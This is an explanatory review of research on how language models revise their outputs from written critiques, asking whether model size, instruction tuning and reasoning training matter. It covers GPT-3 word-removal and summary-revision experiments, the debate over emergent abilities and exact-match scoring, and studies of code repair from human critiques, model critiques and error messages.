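# How well language models use written critiques, by model size and reasoning training

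## What it means for a model to use a written critique

People often ask a language model, a program that has learned to write from a very large body of text, to change its first answer. *RefineBench* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) found that about a tenth of the queries in WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, ask for a revision. Some of those users just want a better version, while others say exactly what they want corrected. In the second case, one can test whether a model, given its earlier output and a written critique of it, produces a new version that does what the critique asks. The result may depend on the model's size and training, and a 2022 experiment suggested that only the very largest models could do it.

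### A small example

Chen, Scheurer and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Code Generation by Training with Natural Language Feedback*, print a case short enough to follow in full. The task is to write a Python function that adds up the three lowest positive numbers in a list. The task text includes one sample case: for the list 10, 20, 30, 40, 50, 60, 7 the answer is 37. A model wrote this:

```python
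def sum_three_smallest_nums(lst):
    lst.sort()
    return sum(lst[:3])
```

The function sorts the list and adds the first three entries. On the sample case that gives 7 + 10 + 20 = 37, which is right. On a list such as −5, 0, 7, 10, 20 it gives 2, where the right answer is again 37. A human annotator pointed out that the code adds the smallest three numbers when the task wants the smallest three positive ones, and wrote that it "needs to disregard negatives and 0". The corrected program has one new line:

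```python
def sum_three_smallest_nums(lst):
    lst = [x for x in lst if x > 0]   # new
    lst.sort()
    return sum(lst[:3])
```

The sequence runs from task to initial output to critique to revision. The *initial output* is the model's first attempt, here the faulty program. A *critique* is a written comment that says what is wrong with an output or how to change it; many papers say "feedback". The *revision*, or "refinement" in many papers, is the new output that the model writes after seeing the other texts. In symbols close to those of Chen and colleagues, the revising model is a probability distribution

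$$\pi(x_1 \mid t, x_0, f),$$

which gives the chance of each possible revision $x_1$ for a task $t$, an initial output $x_0$ and a critique $f$.

Critiques differ in how much of the fix they specify. Annotators in this project had to describe both the fault and the remedy in one to four sentences, without giving whole lines of code, so the model still had to write the code. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) uses a three-level scale: a comment can explain how to fix the fault, only point the fault out, or only state that the answer is wrong. For the program above, examples might be "drop everything at or below zero before sorting", "you are counting negative numbers" and "that's incorrect". A model might be able to correct the program given the first comment but not the third.

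### Four abilities

Getting from the critique to the extra line draws on four abilities, and a model can fail at any of them.

To use a written critique, a model has to understand it. For example, "Disregard negatives and 0" means that those numbers should be filtered out, but a hasty reader could take it to mean that a negative number should produce an error message.

The model has to find the passage to change, because the critique doesn't specify a line. Where the model puts the filter affects the result. If the program picked the three smallest entries of −5, 0, 7, 10, 20 before filtering, the filter would remove −5 and 0 and leave only 7.

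It has to make the change correctly. Writing `>= 0` for `> 0` keeps the zero, and the answer comes out as 17.

And it has to leave the rest intact. The function's name, the sort and the sum were fine already.

Several research groups have divided the task in much the same way. *CodeReviewQA* (2025), a test built on code review comments, breaks acting on a review into multiple-choice questions about the type of change requested, where it belongs and the right solution. Cupiał, Pobłocki and colleagues (2026) add the fourth ability in *What Drives Interactive Improvement from Feedback?* They write that a model must recognize which parts of the feedback it can act on, revise what caused the failure, and preserve what was already correct.

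In ordinary use, these abilities are hard to tell apart. *Seq@K* (Yen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a task in which the model advises on side jobs and is instructed to decline any off-topic question. A user asks whether AI makes painting irrelevant. GPT-5.2 answered, and the feedback stated that it should have declined. Each later version kept the off-topic answer but changed the recommended side job, from live event painting to pet portraits to painting commissions. The model may have misread the critique or applied it to the wrong passage, but the output alone doesn't show which.

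A critique exact enough to need no interpretation can isolate the third ability. *Exact Feedback Is Not Control* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests this with text length. A program reports the draft's word count, the target and the difference. If the draft has $W$ words and the target is $N$, the requested change is $N - W$. If the revision has $W'$ words, the actual change is $W' - W$, which equals the requested change when the correction is exact. If the requested change is a cut of 20 words and the revision cuts only 5, the model has moved in the right direction but is still 15 words over the target.

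Researchers study failures of the fourth ability under the name *over-editing*. *When Models Edit Too Much* (Zhu, Lim and Kan, 2026) defines this as a working repair that changes more code than the smallest fix requires. In the paper's opening example, the fault is in one line. GPT-5.4 deleted five lines and inserted 60, and the result passed the same five tests as the one-line fix. The prompt only asked the model to fix the function and included no critique, but models can also over-edit when given one. The paper measures over-editing by taking the number of token edits between the faulty program and the model's version, scaled by program length, and subtracting the same measure for the smallest repair. A result above zero means the model changed more than it needed to.

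### Guided revision and self-correction

Without a critique, a model must find the faults in its response before it can repair them. Lee and colleagues call revising with a critique *guided refinement* and revising without one *self-refinement*. They define a middle setting in which the model is told about some of the faults and must find the others.

The older term *self-correction* has caused much confusion because papers define it differently. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023) restricts it to correction without external or human feedback, under the name "intrinsic self-correction". *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, a survey by Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), uses it for any procedure in which language models refine responses at the time of use, with or without outside tools and knowledge. Restricting self-correction to revision without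 outside information about what is wrong separates it from the different skill of revising with that information.

Self-correction can also include a written critique. Kamoi and colleagues describe a common three-stage process in which a model writes a response, then feedback on it, then a refined response. If the same model writes all three using the same information, this is self-correction, even if the feedback reads like a human comment. A failing test is closer to a real critique because it provides information from outside the model. But it shows only that the output is wrong (2 instead of 37, for example), and the model still has to work out why.

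The distinction is easy to miss, as in the three-smallest program, where the task itself includes the word "positive." A model that only reread the task could notice the omission and add the filter without help, and its revision might be identical to one written from the critique.

### Critique use and mere improvement

A model's revision can be better than its first answer even if the model did not use the critique. Cupiał and colleagues note that scores can rise over several attempts because of a lucky new sample, a corrected answer format, or more computation. Chen and colleagues raise the same concern about code, since a program that passes every test may be a completely different solution that does not draw on the critique.

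*Critique use* is how far a revision makes the changes requested in the critique, as distinct from improving for other reasons. In the notation above, it concerns the difference between $\pi(x_1 \mid t, x_0, f)$ and $\pi(x_1 \mid t, x_0)$, the distributions of the same model's revisions of the same output with and without the critique. If the two distributions are the same, the critique had no effect, even if every revision is excellent. Don-Yehiya and colleagues test this by having a model revise the same faulty answer once with feedback and once without, then having a second model judge whether the particular fault is gone. Other experiments use a critique written for a different output as a control.

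Conversely, Yen and colleagues report revisions that meet every point in the feedback but fail because they break a requirement that the earlier version satisfied. Critiques can also be wrong. If the annotator had told the model to remove the sort, a revision that followed this advice would have been a worse program but would still have counted as critique use.

*Base capability*, how well a model does the task with no critique, is the main confounder in comparisons between models. Larger models usually have higher base capability and may produce better revisions for that reason alone. A chart of revision quality against model size therefore doesn't show whether larger models use critiques better.

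### Kinds of model

The size of a model is its number of *parameters*, the numerical values that training adjusts. Models in this field have from about one billion to several hundred billion parameters, or more. The count is a rough guide at best. In a *mixture-of-experts* model, only a fraction of the parameters take part in writing each piece of text, so two models of equal size can differ greatly in the computation they use. Companies also often keep the number secret, so researchers rely on outside estimates.

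A *base model* has learned only to continue text. Given a task, a faulty program and a critique, it writes a plausible continuation, which could be a revision or another complaint. Researchers therefore often include one or two worked examples in the prompt, each with a critique and a revision, to make a revision the more likely continuation.

*Instruction tuning* trains a model further, on examples or human preferences, to follow written requests. InstructGPT is the instruction-tuned version of GPT-3, the model family OpenAI released in 2020. A critique is a sort of request, so it is reasonable to expect this training to help models use critiques.

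*Reasoning training* came later. It consists mostly of reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics. The model makes many attempts, and training strengthens whatever led to correct ones. A model trained this way writes a long chain of reasoning before it answers. OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1 are early examples. The effect on critique use is harder to predict. The chain lets the model compare the critique with its output before revising, but the training rewards solving problems rather than revising a text to meet someone else's wishes.

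### Sampling and scores

At each step, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text. *Greedy decoding* always picks the most likely piece, so the same prompt should give the same output each time. *Sampling* picks a piece at random according to the probabilities, and a setting called *temperature* controls how often it picks something other than the most likely piece. With sampling, a model may fix a program on one attempt and fail on another, so its ability to fix that program is measured as a success rate. Chen and colleagues sampled 30 programs per task at a temperature of 0.8.

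*Exact match* counts an output as correct only if it matches a target text character for character. It works well for tasks with one right answer, such as deleting three named words from a sentence. On such tasks it tests all four abilities at once, because a stray comma is enough to fail. It works badly for programs, because different code can return the same answers. For example, the corrected function above could be written as the single line `return sum(sorted(x for x in lst if x > 0)[:3])`, which matches almost none of the target text.

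That is why work on code relies on tests. The usual score is *pass@k*, the estimated probability that at least one of $k$ sampled programs passes all the tests for a task. Drawing exactly $k$ programs and checking whether any passes gives a very noisy estimate. At OpenAI, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, instead draw a larger number $n$, count the $c$ programs that pass, and compute

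$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}},$$

averaged over all tasks. The fraction is the share of all possible selections of $k$ programs that contain no correct one. Suppose 3 of 30 programs pass. Then pass@1 is 3/30, or 10%. For $k = 10$ there are 30,045,015 ways to choose ten programs, and 8,436,285 of them miss all three correct ones, so pass@10 is 1 − 0.28, or about 72%. The tempting shortcut $1 - (1 - 0.1)^{10}$ gives 65%, and on average it comes out too low.

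The rise from 10% to 72% involves no critique. Every draw starts from the same prompt, which is why Yen and colleagues describe pass@k as blind to feedback. Researchers can still use the formula to score revisions by putting the initial output and the critique into that prompt, but the tests then check only whether the new program works. They don't detect over-editing, which exact match penalizes most.

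### The claim under test

Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2022) concluded from an experiment with GPT-3 models in *Training Language Models with Language Feedback* that only the largest, at 175 billion parameters, accurately incorporated feedback. They repeated the conclusion in *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale* (2023). This is a much stronger claim than "larger models use critiques better", since it implies a size below which models practically cannot use critiques. The researchers used only the 175-billion-parameter models in the rest of their experiments because their training method depends on a model that can turn human critiques into good revisions.

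## GPT-3 and human feedback on summaries, 2022 to 2023

Scheurer and colleagues ran the 2022 experiment as a preliminary check for Imitation learning from Language Feedback (ILF), their method for training a model on the best revisions made from human critiques. They first had GPT-3 models of four sizes remove specified words from a sentence, a simple and tightly controlled task. Then they had the largest model revise summaries of Reddit posts.

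### The word-removal test

A program generated each sentence by combining one to ten insults from a fixed list of 25 with the phrase "nice person", as in "You are such a jerk, and a nice person, and an idiot." The prompt began with a description of the text as full of offensive words, followed by the sentence and the instruction "The ideal text should remove the word jerk, but otherwise be unchanged". It ended with "You are" for the model to complete. In this example, the correct completion was "such a nice person and an idiot."

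The sentence serves as the initial output, though the model did not write it, and the request to remove "jerk" serves as the critique. Each request named one, two or three words to remove. Few critiques in real use are this exact. Each model wrote one revision per prompt with greedy decoding, and the researchers scored it by exact match. There were 50 sentences for each number of insults. If the researchers tested every possible combination of number of insults and number of words to remove, they had 1,350 prompts per model, which is consistent with their published standard errors.

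The four models, Ada, Babbage, Curie and Davinci, each came in a plain and an instruction-tuned version. In their 2023 paper Scheurer and colleagues report these percentages of exact matches, with standard errors:

| | Ada (about 350M) | Babbage (about 1.3B) | Curie (about 6.7B) | Davinci (175B) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3 | 1.2 ± 0.3 | 1.7 ± 0.4 | 8.2 ± 0.7 | 38.5 ± 1.3 |
| Instruction-tuned | 1.6 ± 0.3 | 2.2 ± 0.4 | 6.0 ± 0.6 | 35.8 ± 1.3 |

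The 2022 scores differ from these by 0.6 points at most. The model sizes are outside estimates.

The claim that only the largest models can use feedback is based on the difference between Curie and Davinci. Davinci still failed on more than six prompts in ten, so the researchers were generous to say it incorporated feedback "accurately".

A model could score 11% without reading the critique by deleting every insult, because the critique mentioned all of the insults in 150 of the 1,350 prompts. All three smaller models scored below that, so their results are no evidence that they used the critique. Davinci scored far above 11%.

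Instruction tuning did not help. The tuned Davinci scored slightly below the base Davinci, though the difference could be chance, and the tuned Curie also did worse. The prompt may be the reason, because it reads like a document to continue and breaks off mid-sentence, which suits a base model better than one trained to answer requests. The researchers report no results for other wordings.

### Gaps in the test

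Davinci is 26 times the size of Curie, and the test included no models of intermediate size. If there was a threshold, it could have been at 10 billion parameters or at 150 billion. All the models came from one family, so the test can't show whether a different 7-billion-parameter model would have failed in the same way.

The researchers also didn't check whether the small models could do the rest of the task. To match the target, a model has to copy every remaining insult in order, and a model that can't copy a long sentence will fail even if it understands the critique. A run in which the models only had to repeat the sentence would have helped distinguish failures to copy from failures to use the critique.

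The format may also have lowered scores. Deleting only "jerk" leaves a stray article and a stray "and", which the model must also remove, and the prompt contained no worked example of this. The printed target also lacks the comma that the original sentence has before "and an idiot". If the real targets looked like that, a model that followed the instruction to leave everything else unchanged failed the exact match.

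Later tests of similar edits cover some of the missing sizes. In *CUTE*, Edman, Schmid and Fraser (2024) gave instruction-tuned models of 7 to 132 billion parameters small text tasks, including deleting every occurrence of a word from a short sentence. Each prompt included four worked examples. Larger models tended to do better, and the models were better at editing words than letters. Even so, the 104-billion-parameter Command-R+ got 72% of letter deletions right.

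Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Byte Language Models*, trained much smaller models, with 200 million to 3 billion parameters, on data that included tasks like those in CUTE. Over the whole CUTE test, an ordinary 200-million-parameter model scored 70%, and one that reads text byte by byte instead of in word fragments scored 99%. So a model smaller than Ada can learn to make exact edits if it is trained on that task. GPT-3 had only one sentence of instruction, which is closer to how a user gives a model a critique.

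### How all-or-nothing scoring can create a threshold

Exact match gives no credit for a revision that is nearly right, and this alone can make steady improvement look like a sudden jump. Suppose that writing the target takes 20 steps, one for each word or piece of a word, and that a model gets each step right with probability $p$, independently of the others. Its exact-match score is then

$$S = p^{20}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad p = S^{1/20}.$$

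For the four GPT-3 scores, this gives per-step accuracies of about 0.80, 0.82, 0.88 (Curie) and 0.95 (Davinci). By this estimate Curie, which supposedly could not use feedback, got 88% of steps right. Per-step accuracy appears to rise smoothly, and the score rises sharply only with Davinci because 0.88 to the 20th power is only about 0.08.

Twenty is a rough figure, since a sentence with ten insults is much longer than a sentence with one. At a success rate of 0.80 per step, a model would complete about a third of five-step targets but only about one in 800 thirty-step targets. Breaking down the scores by sentence length would be a good way to check the argument, but neither paper does this.

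Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, made the general case. Researchers had been describing many "emergent abilities", meaning abilities that small models lack and large ones have, with a sharp and unpredictable change somewhere in between. Schaeffer and colleagues argued that the sharpness often comes from the choice of score. They start from the well-known finding that a model's average error in predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word) falls smoothly as models grow. For a model with $N$ parameters they write the chance of a correct token as

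$$p(N) = \exp\!\left(-\left(\frac{N}{c}\right)^{\alpha}\right),$$

where $c$ is a positive constant and $\alpha$ a negative one. If the score requires all $L$ tokens of an answer to be right, it is roughly $p(N)^L$, which stays near zero for a long time and then shoots up. If the score instead counts the wrong tokens, it is roughly $L(1 - p(N))$, which improves gradually.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested this on the same four sizes of GPT-3, the only ones that OpenAI's public service then offered. The tasks were multiplying two-digit numbers and adding four-digit numbers. When the whole answer had to be right, performance on answers of four or five digits jumped with size. When they rescored the same outputs by the number of tokens one would have to insert, delete or replace to correct them, performance improved steadily with size instead. With more test questions, even the small models scored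 above chance on the strict measure. They also found that more than 92% of the abilities another researcher had labelled emergent in BIG-Bench, a large collection of language model tests, appeared under just two scores, one of which was exact string match.

Schaeffer and colleagues did not study word removal, but one can put its published scores into their formula. Taking logarithms gives

$$-\ln S = L\left(\frac{N}{c}\right)^{\alpha}.$$

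The length $L$ is now only a constant factor, so the guess of 20 steps no longer matters. A curve through the scores of Babbage and Curie has $\alpha \approx -0.30$ and predicts 38.8% for Davinci, which scored 38.5%. Some of that agreement is luck, since moving Babbage's score by one standard error shifts the prediction to as low as 35% or as high as 43%, and the slightly different 2022 scores would have given 49%. For the instruction-tuned models, the same method predicts 22% for Davinci, well below its actual 35.8%. So the plain models' scores can be explained without a threshold, but the tuned models improved faster than the formula allows.

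More fundamentally, the argument is hard to apply to critiques because the steps of a revision are not equally important. A model that copied the sentence perfectly but ignored the request to remove "jerk" would get nearly every token right. A smoother score, such as a count of wrong tokens, would therefore hide its failure to use the critique. It would be better to report separately how often the model removed the named words and how often it preserved the rest of the sentence. Scheurer and colleagues report neither rate, so their scores could reflect either a gradual improvement in copying or a sudden improvement in understanding the request.

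### Replies to the scoring argument

Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledged that tokens are not really independent. They claimed only that some reported emergent abilities look like products of the analysis, and they did not rule out that language models can have such abilities.

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) gave the most direct reply in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*. They trained more than 30 models, from 300 million to 32 billion parameters, from scratch on the same collection of text. They then compared the models by *pre-training loss*, the average error in predicting the next token of the training text. On eight of twelve tests, performance improved steadily as the loss fell. On the other four (two sets of exam questions and two of school mathematics problems), the models stayed at chance level until the loss fell to about 2.2, then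 began to improve.

For the exam questions, Du and colleagues replaced right-or-wrong scoring with the probability that the model assigned to the correct answer, and the threshold remained. A second smooth measure, the Brier score, gave a less clear result because it improved even before the threshold, though the researchers argue that such an improvement need not mean the model is better at the task.

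Du and colleagues also found that models of different sizes performed alike once they had the same loss. Among models trained on equal amounts of text, larger ones reach a lower loss, so a threshold in loss will look like a threshold in size. But a smaller model can reach the same loss if it is trained on more text. Du and colleagues point out that LLaMA-13B, a later model, beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on one of these exam tests. None of their tests involved revising a text, but if critique use follows the same pattern, the figure of 175 billion applies only to the GPT-3 family as OpenAI trained it, and better-trained models could use critiques with far fewer parameters.

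The wider dispute over whether such abilities appear suddenly is still open. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, concludes that smoother scoring removes some jumps in performance but not others. For example, in some experiments, training runs that differ only in their random starting point end up in two distinct groups. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes the question as contested.

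### Revising summaries of Reddit posts

Only the instruction-tuned 175-billion-parameter model revised real summaries. These experiments therefore can't show whether size affects how well a model uses critiques, but they do show how well the supposedly capable model handled critiques of ordinary text.

In the 2022 study, the model summarized 100 Reddit posts, two of the researchers wrote critiques, and the model wrote 20 revisions of each summary. One post came from a woman who suspected that her boyfriend had visited an old flame. The first summary was about whether she should question her "committed" boyfriend about it. The critique called for removing "committed" and adding several facts, including that the visit would have been about four months into the relationship, that he had denied it when they were both drunk, and that he had lied to her before. One revision removed "committed"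 and mentioned the denial, the earlier lies and that the suspected visit was early in the relationship, but left out the four months. When the model had to improve the summary without a critique, it kept "committed" and added only that she was torn.

Other revisions went less well. A second poster felt uneasy about spending Mother's Day with a boyfriend's parents. The critique was that the summary should mention that the couple had not yet discussed a future together and that the poster could not be with their own mother that day. In one revision, the model misstated the first point, writing that the couple had not talked about their relationship, and left out the second. It also advised the poster to go, which was not part of the critique.

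Scheurer and colleagues used another model to pick, from the 20 revisions, the one closest in meaning to the critique. One of the researchers judged that 72% of the chosen revisions took up at least one point from the critique, compared with 15% when the model had no critique. That is a large effect, but the standard was lenient because many critiques made several points. The people who wrote the critiques also knew what the model needed and were instructed to say how to improve the summary.

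The 2023 study was much larger and used critiques from 31 annotators hired through Surge AI, a data-labelling company. Each annotator read a post and the model's summary of it, then described the summary's most important shortcoming as briefly as possible. There were few other rules about form, so a critique could point out a fault without saying how to fix it. About 77% of the critiques concerned missing information, 16% accuracy and 5% coherence. Writing a critique took about three minutes on average, almost as long as writing an ideal summary of the post.

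The model then revised the summaries under two conditions. In one, the prompt contained the critique and asked for a better summary that incorporated it. In the other, the prompt just asked for a better summary. There was also a best-of-five version, in which the model wrote five revisions with the critique and then rated how well each one incorporated it. For 500 posts, evaluators compared the results with the initial summaries, counting a tie as half a win, and crowd workers checked whether each text dealt with the critique's most important point. Scheurer and colleagues found:

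| | Preferred to the initial summary | Addressed the main point |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Revision without critique | 59.4% | 30.8% |
| Revision with critique | 63.9% | 49.6% |
| Best of five with critique | 69.1% | 57.4% |
| Annotator's own summary | 83.2% | 74.0% |

In the first column, 50% would mean no improvement. Most of the model's gain came without any critique. Adding the critique raised the preference rate by another 4.5 points, but each figure has a standard error of about 2 points, so that difference could be due to chance.

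The effect is much clearer in the second column. Giving the model the critique raised the share of revisions that addressed its main point by 18.8 percentage points, which is too large to be sampling error, so the model did use the critiques. But it still missed the main point about half the time. Without the critique, 69.2% of revisions missed that point, so the critique fixed only about 27% of those misses (18.8 out of 69.2).

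Length probably helps explain how the model addressed the main point in 30.8% of cases without having seen the critique. The initial summaries averaged 29 tokens and the annotators' own summaries 41, and most complaints were about something missing, so a revision has a fair chance of supplying the missing fact just by being longer. In a separate comparison of ways to choose among five revisions, always taking the longest beat a random choice 65% of the time. Choosing by the model's own ratings, the method used for the best-of-five results, did so only 56% of the time.

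The researchers also did not report a best-of-five choice among revisions written without the critique, so it is unclear how much of the best-of-five row's advantage comes from the critique. Some of the rise from 49.6% to 57.4% may come from having several attempts, which would help any model.

Even a perfect reviser might not have reached 100%. Crowd workers found the critique's main point in only 74% of the ideal summaries, although the same annotator wrote both the critique and the ideal summary for each post. Some critiques may have asked for more than would fit in 48 tokens, the limit for both the annotators and the model. When the model reached the limit mid-sentence, the researchers removed the unfinished sentence, along with any correction in it.

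## Repairing code from written feedback

Programs are easier to grade than summaries because tests can check each revision, so the result doesn't depend on an evaluator's taste or the length of the text. Researchers have used code repair to test models much smaller than the largest GPT-3, and to compare human critiques with model critiques and plain error messages.

### One-sentence hints

A year before the GPT-3 experiment, Austin, Odena and colleagues had people guide a Google model in conversation to fix its programming mistakes (*Program Synthesis with Large Language Models*, 2021). The tasks came from Mostly Basic Programming Problems (MBPP), a set of 974 short Python exercises that crowdworkers wrote for the project, including the one about the three lowest positive numbers.

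On each of 50 exercises, the model wrote a program and a participant replied with a one-sentence hint or correction, up to four times. Participants could name functions and variables but could not paste large pieces of code. The model solved 30% of the exercises on its first attempt, 55% after one hint and just over 65% after four, so the hints halved its error rate.

Extra attempts alone would have raised the score somewhat, but the model solved fewer exercises with five independent attempts and no hints than with a single hint. The hints also led it to solve ten exercises that it could not solve without help.

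Participants found small mistakes the easiest to correct. If a program used a module without importing it, one reply pointing this out was usually enough. Other hints restated part of the task. One exercise asked for the most common words in a dictionary, and only the tests showed that the function should return the top four in descending order. The model missed this even though the tests were in its prompt, but it solved the exercise after a participant told it to sort the output, reverse the order and return the first four. The model did badly when a hint referred to an earlier version. Asking it to go back to its previous response rarely worked, especially as the conversation got longer.

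The experiment doesn't show whether model size mattered. Austin and colleagues trained models of 244 million to 137 billion parameters but used only one in the conversations. They don't give its size when they describe the experiment, though it was probably the largest.

### A model with 6 billion parameters

Chen and colleagues used a far smaller model, CodeGen-Mono, which has 6.1 billion parameters. This is slightly fewer than Curie, the GPT-3 model that mostly failed at word removal. CodeGen-Mono's developers trained it on general text and then on code, but not to follow instructions.

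Chen and colleagues used only the MBPP tasks (about 321) for which all 30 of the model's programs were wrong. For each task, an annotator picked a failed program that looked fairly easy to correct, then wrote a critique and a corrected version with as few changes as possible. The researchers discarded cases where the critique was wrong, or where the correction failed the tests or changed too much of the program.

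The prompt included one worked example of a revision. In a control run, the researchers shuffled the critiques so that each program came with one about a different program. They then fine-tuned a copy of the model, meaning that they trained it further, on 44 of the annotators' cases. They tested this copy on 128 other tasks:

| | pass@1 | pass@10 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original model, unrelated critique | 0.4% | 4.0% |
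| Original model, matching critique | 2.0% | 13.8% |
| Fine-tuned model, matching critique | 19% | 47% |

The original model did use the critiques, since it succeeded five times as often with the right critique as with an unrelated one, but 98% of its revisions still failed. The control may slightly exaggerate the benefit, because an unrelated critique can mislead a model and there was no run without a critique. The few successes in the control run are consistent with the model's 30 earlier failures on these tasks, since a model that solves a task once in 250 attempts has an 89% chance of failing 30 times in a row.

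Fine-tuning on 44 examples corrected much of the original model's weakness, raising pass@1 almost tenfold without adding any parameters. The original model may mainly have lacked practice at writing a lightly edited copy of the old program after a critique. Some of the increase may also have come from the fine-tuned model learning to spot common faults without relying on the critique. Chen and colleagues do not report testing the fine-tuned model with unrelated critiques, so the size of that effect is unknown.

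When the fine-tuned model made ten revisions per task, at least one passed for 47% of tasks. If every revision had the same 19% chance of passing, the figure would be 88%, so the model must have repaired some programs often and others almost never. Even with 30 attempts per task, it found no correct revision for 39% of tasks.

Chen and colleagues found that the average pass rate fell steadily as a critique named more bugs. In a sample of 50 human critiques, the average was 1.8 bugs. A program passes only if every necessary repair is right, so each additional repair adds a chance of failure, much as longer sentences are harder to get right under exact match. Chen and colleagues suggest giving the model one step of the critique at a time. That might help, but programs with many bugs may also be harder to repair no matter how the critique is presented.

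Two of the programs show how much the required repairs can vary. One was supposed to return the angle of a complex number, and the annotator said to replace a comma with a plus sign. The other was supposed to check whether a grid of numbers was a magic square, in which every row, column and diagonal has the same sum, but it checked whether various totals were equal to their own squares. The annotator explained that it should collect all the sums in one list and check that they were the same, which requires a model to rewrite most of the function.

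In *Learning from Natural Language Feedback*, the journal version of the work, Chen, Scheurer and colleagues (2024) also tried larger models as revisers. They gave the human critiques to gpt-3.5-turbo and gpt-4, two instruction-tuned OpenAI models, with two worked examples in the prompt. They did not report how many programs each model repaired. Instead, they trained new copies of CodeGen-Mono on the correct revisions, as in ILF, and tested how well those copies solved 100 other tasks without any critique. The copy trained on revisions from the fine-tuned CodeGen-Mono had a pass@1 of 36%, compared with 34% for gpt-3.5-turbo's revisions and 32% for gpt-4's. Without this training, CodeGen-Mono scored 26%.

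This result doesn't show that the 6-billion-parameter model used critiques better than GPT-4. The researchers removed failed revisions before training, so a reviser that failed often could still have supplied good training data. The differences are also small for a test of 100 tasks. The result still matters for the practical side of the 2022 claim, because Scheurer and colleagues had relied on a 175-billion-parameter reviser, and here a model with less than a twentieth as many parameters did that job after training on 44 examples.

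### Human critiques and model critiques

A bad critique can make a revision fail even if the model is good at using critiques. Chen and colleagues found bad critiques when they had InstructGPT critique the same kind of program. In a sample of 50, 14% of its critiques pointed out nothing to correct and 8% were irrelevant. The entire critique of one faulty program was "Great job!" Human critiques were almost three times as long on average and named more bugs. Yet InstructGPT's revisions were often correct even when its critique was not, so it must have repaired some programs without useful guidance.

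Olausson, Inala and colleagues (2023), in *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?*, separated the roles of critic and repairer. A model wrote a program, and if it failed its tests, a model explained why and the same or another model wrote a repair. They used three instruction-tuned models: Code Llama with 13 billion parameters, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The problems came from HumanEval, a set of short Python functions, and APPS, a harder collection that includes competition problems.

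Repair often helped only modestly when the same model wrote the program, the feedback and the repair. Olausson and colleagues counted every repair as an attempt and compared repair with writing the same total number of programs from scratch. On APPS, GPT-4 did 5% better with repair, in relative terms, when it wrote ten programs and repaired each once. It did 3% worse when it wrote two programs and repaired each ten times. Starting with more programs makes it more likely that at least one is close to correct, while repeated repairs rarely fix a program that is far from correct.

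Critiques from a stronger model clearly improved code repair. Code Llama did better with critiques from GPT-3.5, and on HumanEval it did better still with critiques from GPT-4. GPT-4's critiques also helped GPT-3.5 on APPS. In each pairing, the weaker model did better than when it used its own critiques or made the same number of fresh attempts. Code Llama, with 13 billion parameters, could therefore use critiques that it could not have written itself.

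GPT-4 also had room to improve as a critic. Sixteen participants wrote critiques of 40 of its failed APPS programs, two for each program. GPT-4 then wrote 25 repairs from each human critique and 25 from each of two critiques of its own. The share of repairs that passed all the tests was:

| Problem level | GPT-4's critiques | Human critiques |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Introductory | 42.6% | 62.2% |
| Interview | 19.3% | 45.7% |
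| Competition | 3.7% | 14.7% |
| All | 33.3% | 52.6% |

Only two of the participants' 80 critiques contained pseudocode or explicit Python beyond single expressions, so the participants had not simply handed over the solution. The more important difference between the human and GPT-4 critiques was accuracy. On a quick reading, the researchers judged 32 of GPT-4's 80 critiques plainly inaccurate, compared with 7 of the 80 human ones.

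By a rough calculation, accuracy could explain nearly the whole gap. If inaccurate critiques never led to a working repair, GPT-4 succeeded about 56% of the time with its own accurate critiques and about 58% of the time with accurate human ones, so it used an accurate critique about equally well whoever wrote it. That assumption is too strict, because models sometimes repair a program despite a bad critique, as InstructGPT did. Even with human critiques, GPT-4 failed on 85% of its attempts at competition problems, so a correct critique of a hard problem may still leave the model with most of the repair to work out.

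In *Generate-Feedback-Refine*, Pan, Phang and colleagues (2025) varied the strength of the models that wrote the first program, the critique and the revision. They found that weaker models could sometimes write critiques as useful as those of stronger models. A full round of critique and revision consistently helped on APPS and on DS-1000, another programming benchmark. On MBPP it mainly helped when a weaker model had written the first program. This is probably because strong models already solve most of these basic exercises, which leaves few programs to improve.

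In 2026, Cupiał and colleagues ran a much larger comparison of thirteen openly available models with 1 to 120 billion parameters, each serving as both reviser and critic. On Codeforces, a set of competitive programming problems, the revisers had up to ten attempts. On average, they reached 52.8% when they retried with only their earlier attempts to go on, 57.0% with their own critiques, and 68.7% with the most helpful critic for each reviser. Good critiques from another model therefore added about 16 points over retrying alone. Picking the best critic after seeing the results slightly overstates this gain, but it is still too large to dismiss.

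Gains varied more across revisers than across critics, and Cupiał and colleagues conclude that the ability to use feedback is a central bottleneck. The comparison alone doesn't establish this, because the gains include improvement from retrying, which depends on the reviser and not on the critic. Retrying alone raised the average Codeforces score by 17.8 points, about half of the 35.1-point gain with the best critics. Some revisers may have gained more because they were better at retrying.

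Parameter count was also a poor predictor of how much a model gained from feedback. GPT-OSS-120B solved more Codeforces problems on the first attempt than Gemma4-31B, which has about a quarter as many parameters, but Gemma4-31B usually gained much more from the feedback and ended up solving more. This doesn't show that extra computation is useless, because GPT-OSS-120B is a mixture-of-experts model that uses only a small fraction of its parameters at a time.

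### Error messages

Very small models can also repair some programs if the feedback is specific enough. McAndrews (2026), in *Feedback Over Form*, ran models of 1 to 3 billion parameters on a laptop. A model wrote a program, the computer ran the benchmark's tests, and a model revised the program using Python's error report. The loop ended when the program passed or after three revisions. The 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 rose from 46.7% to 57.3% on HumanEval and from 59.9% to 67.0% on a checked version of MBPP.

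These percentages are averages over five runs, and the increases are much larger than the variation between runs. But the model had only one attempt without feedback and up to four with it. McAndrews did not test four fresh attempts without feedback, the comparison Olausson and colleagues insisted on, so an unknown part of the gain comes from trying again.

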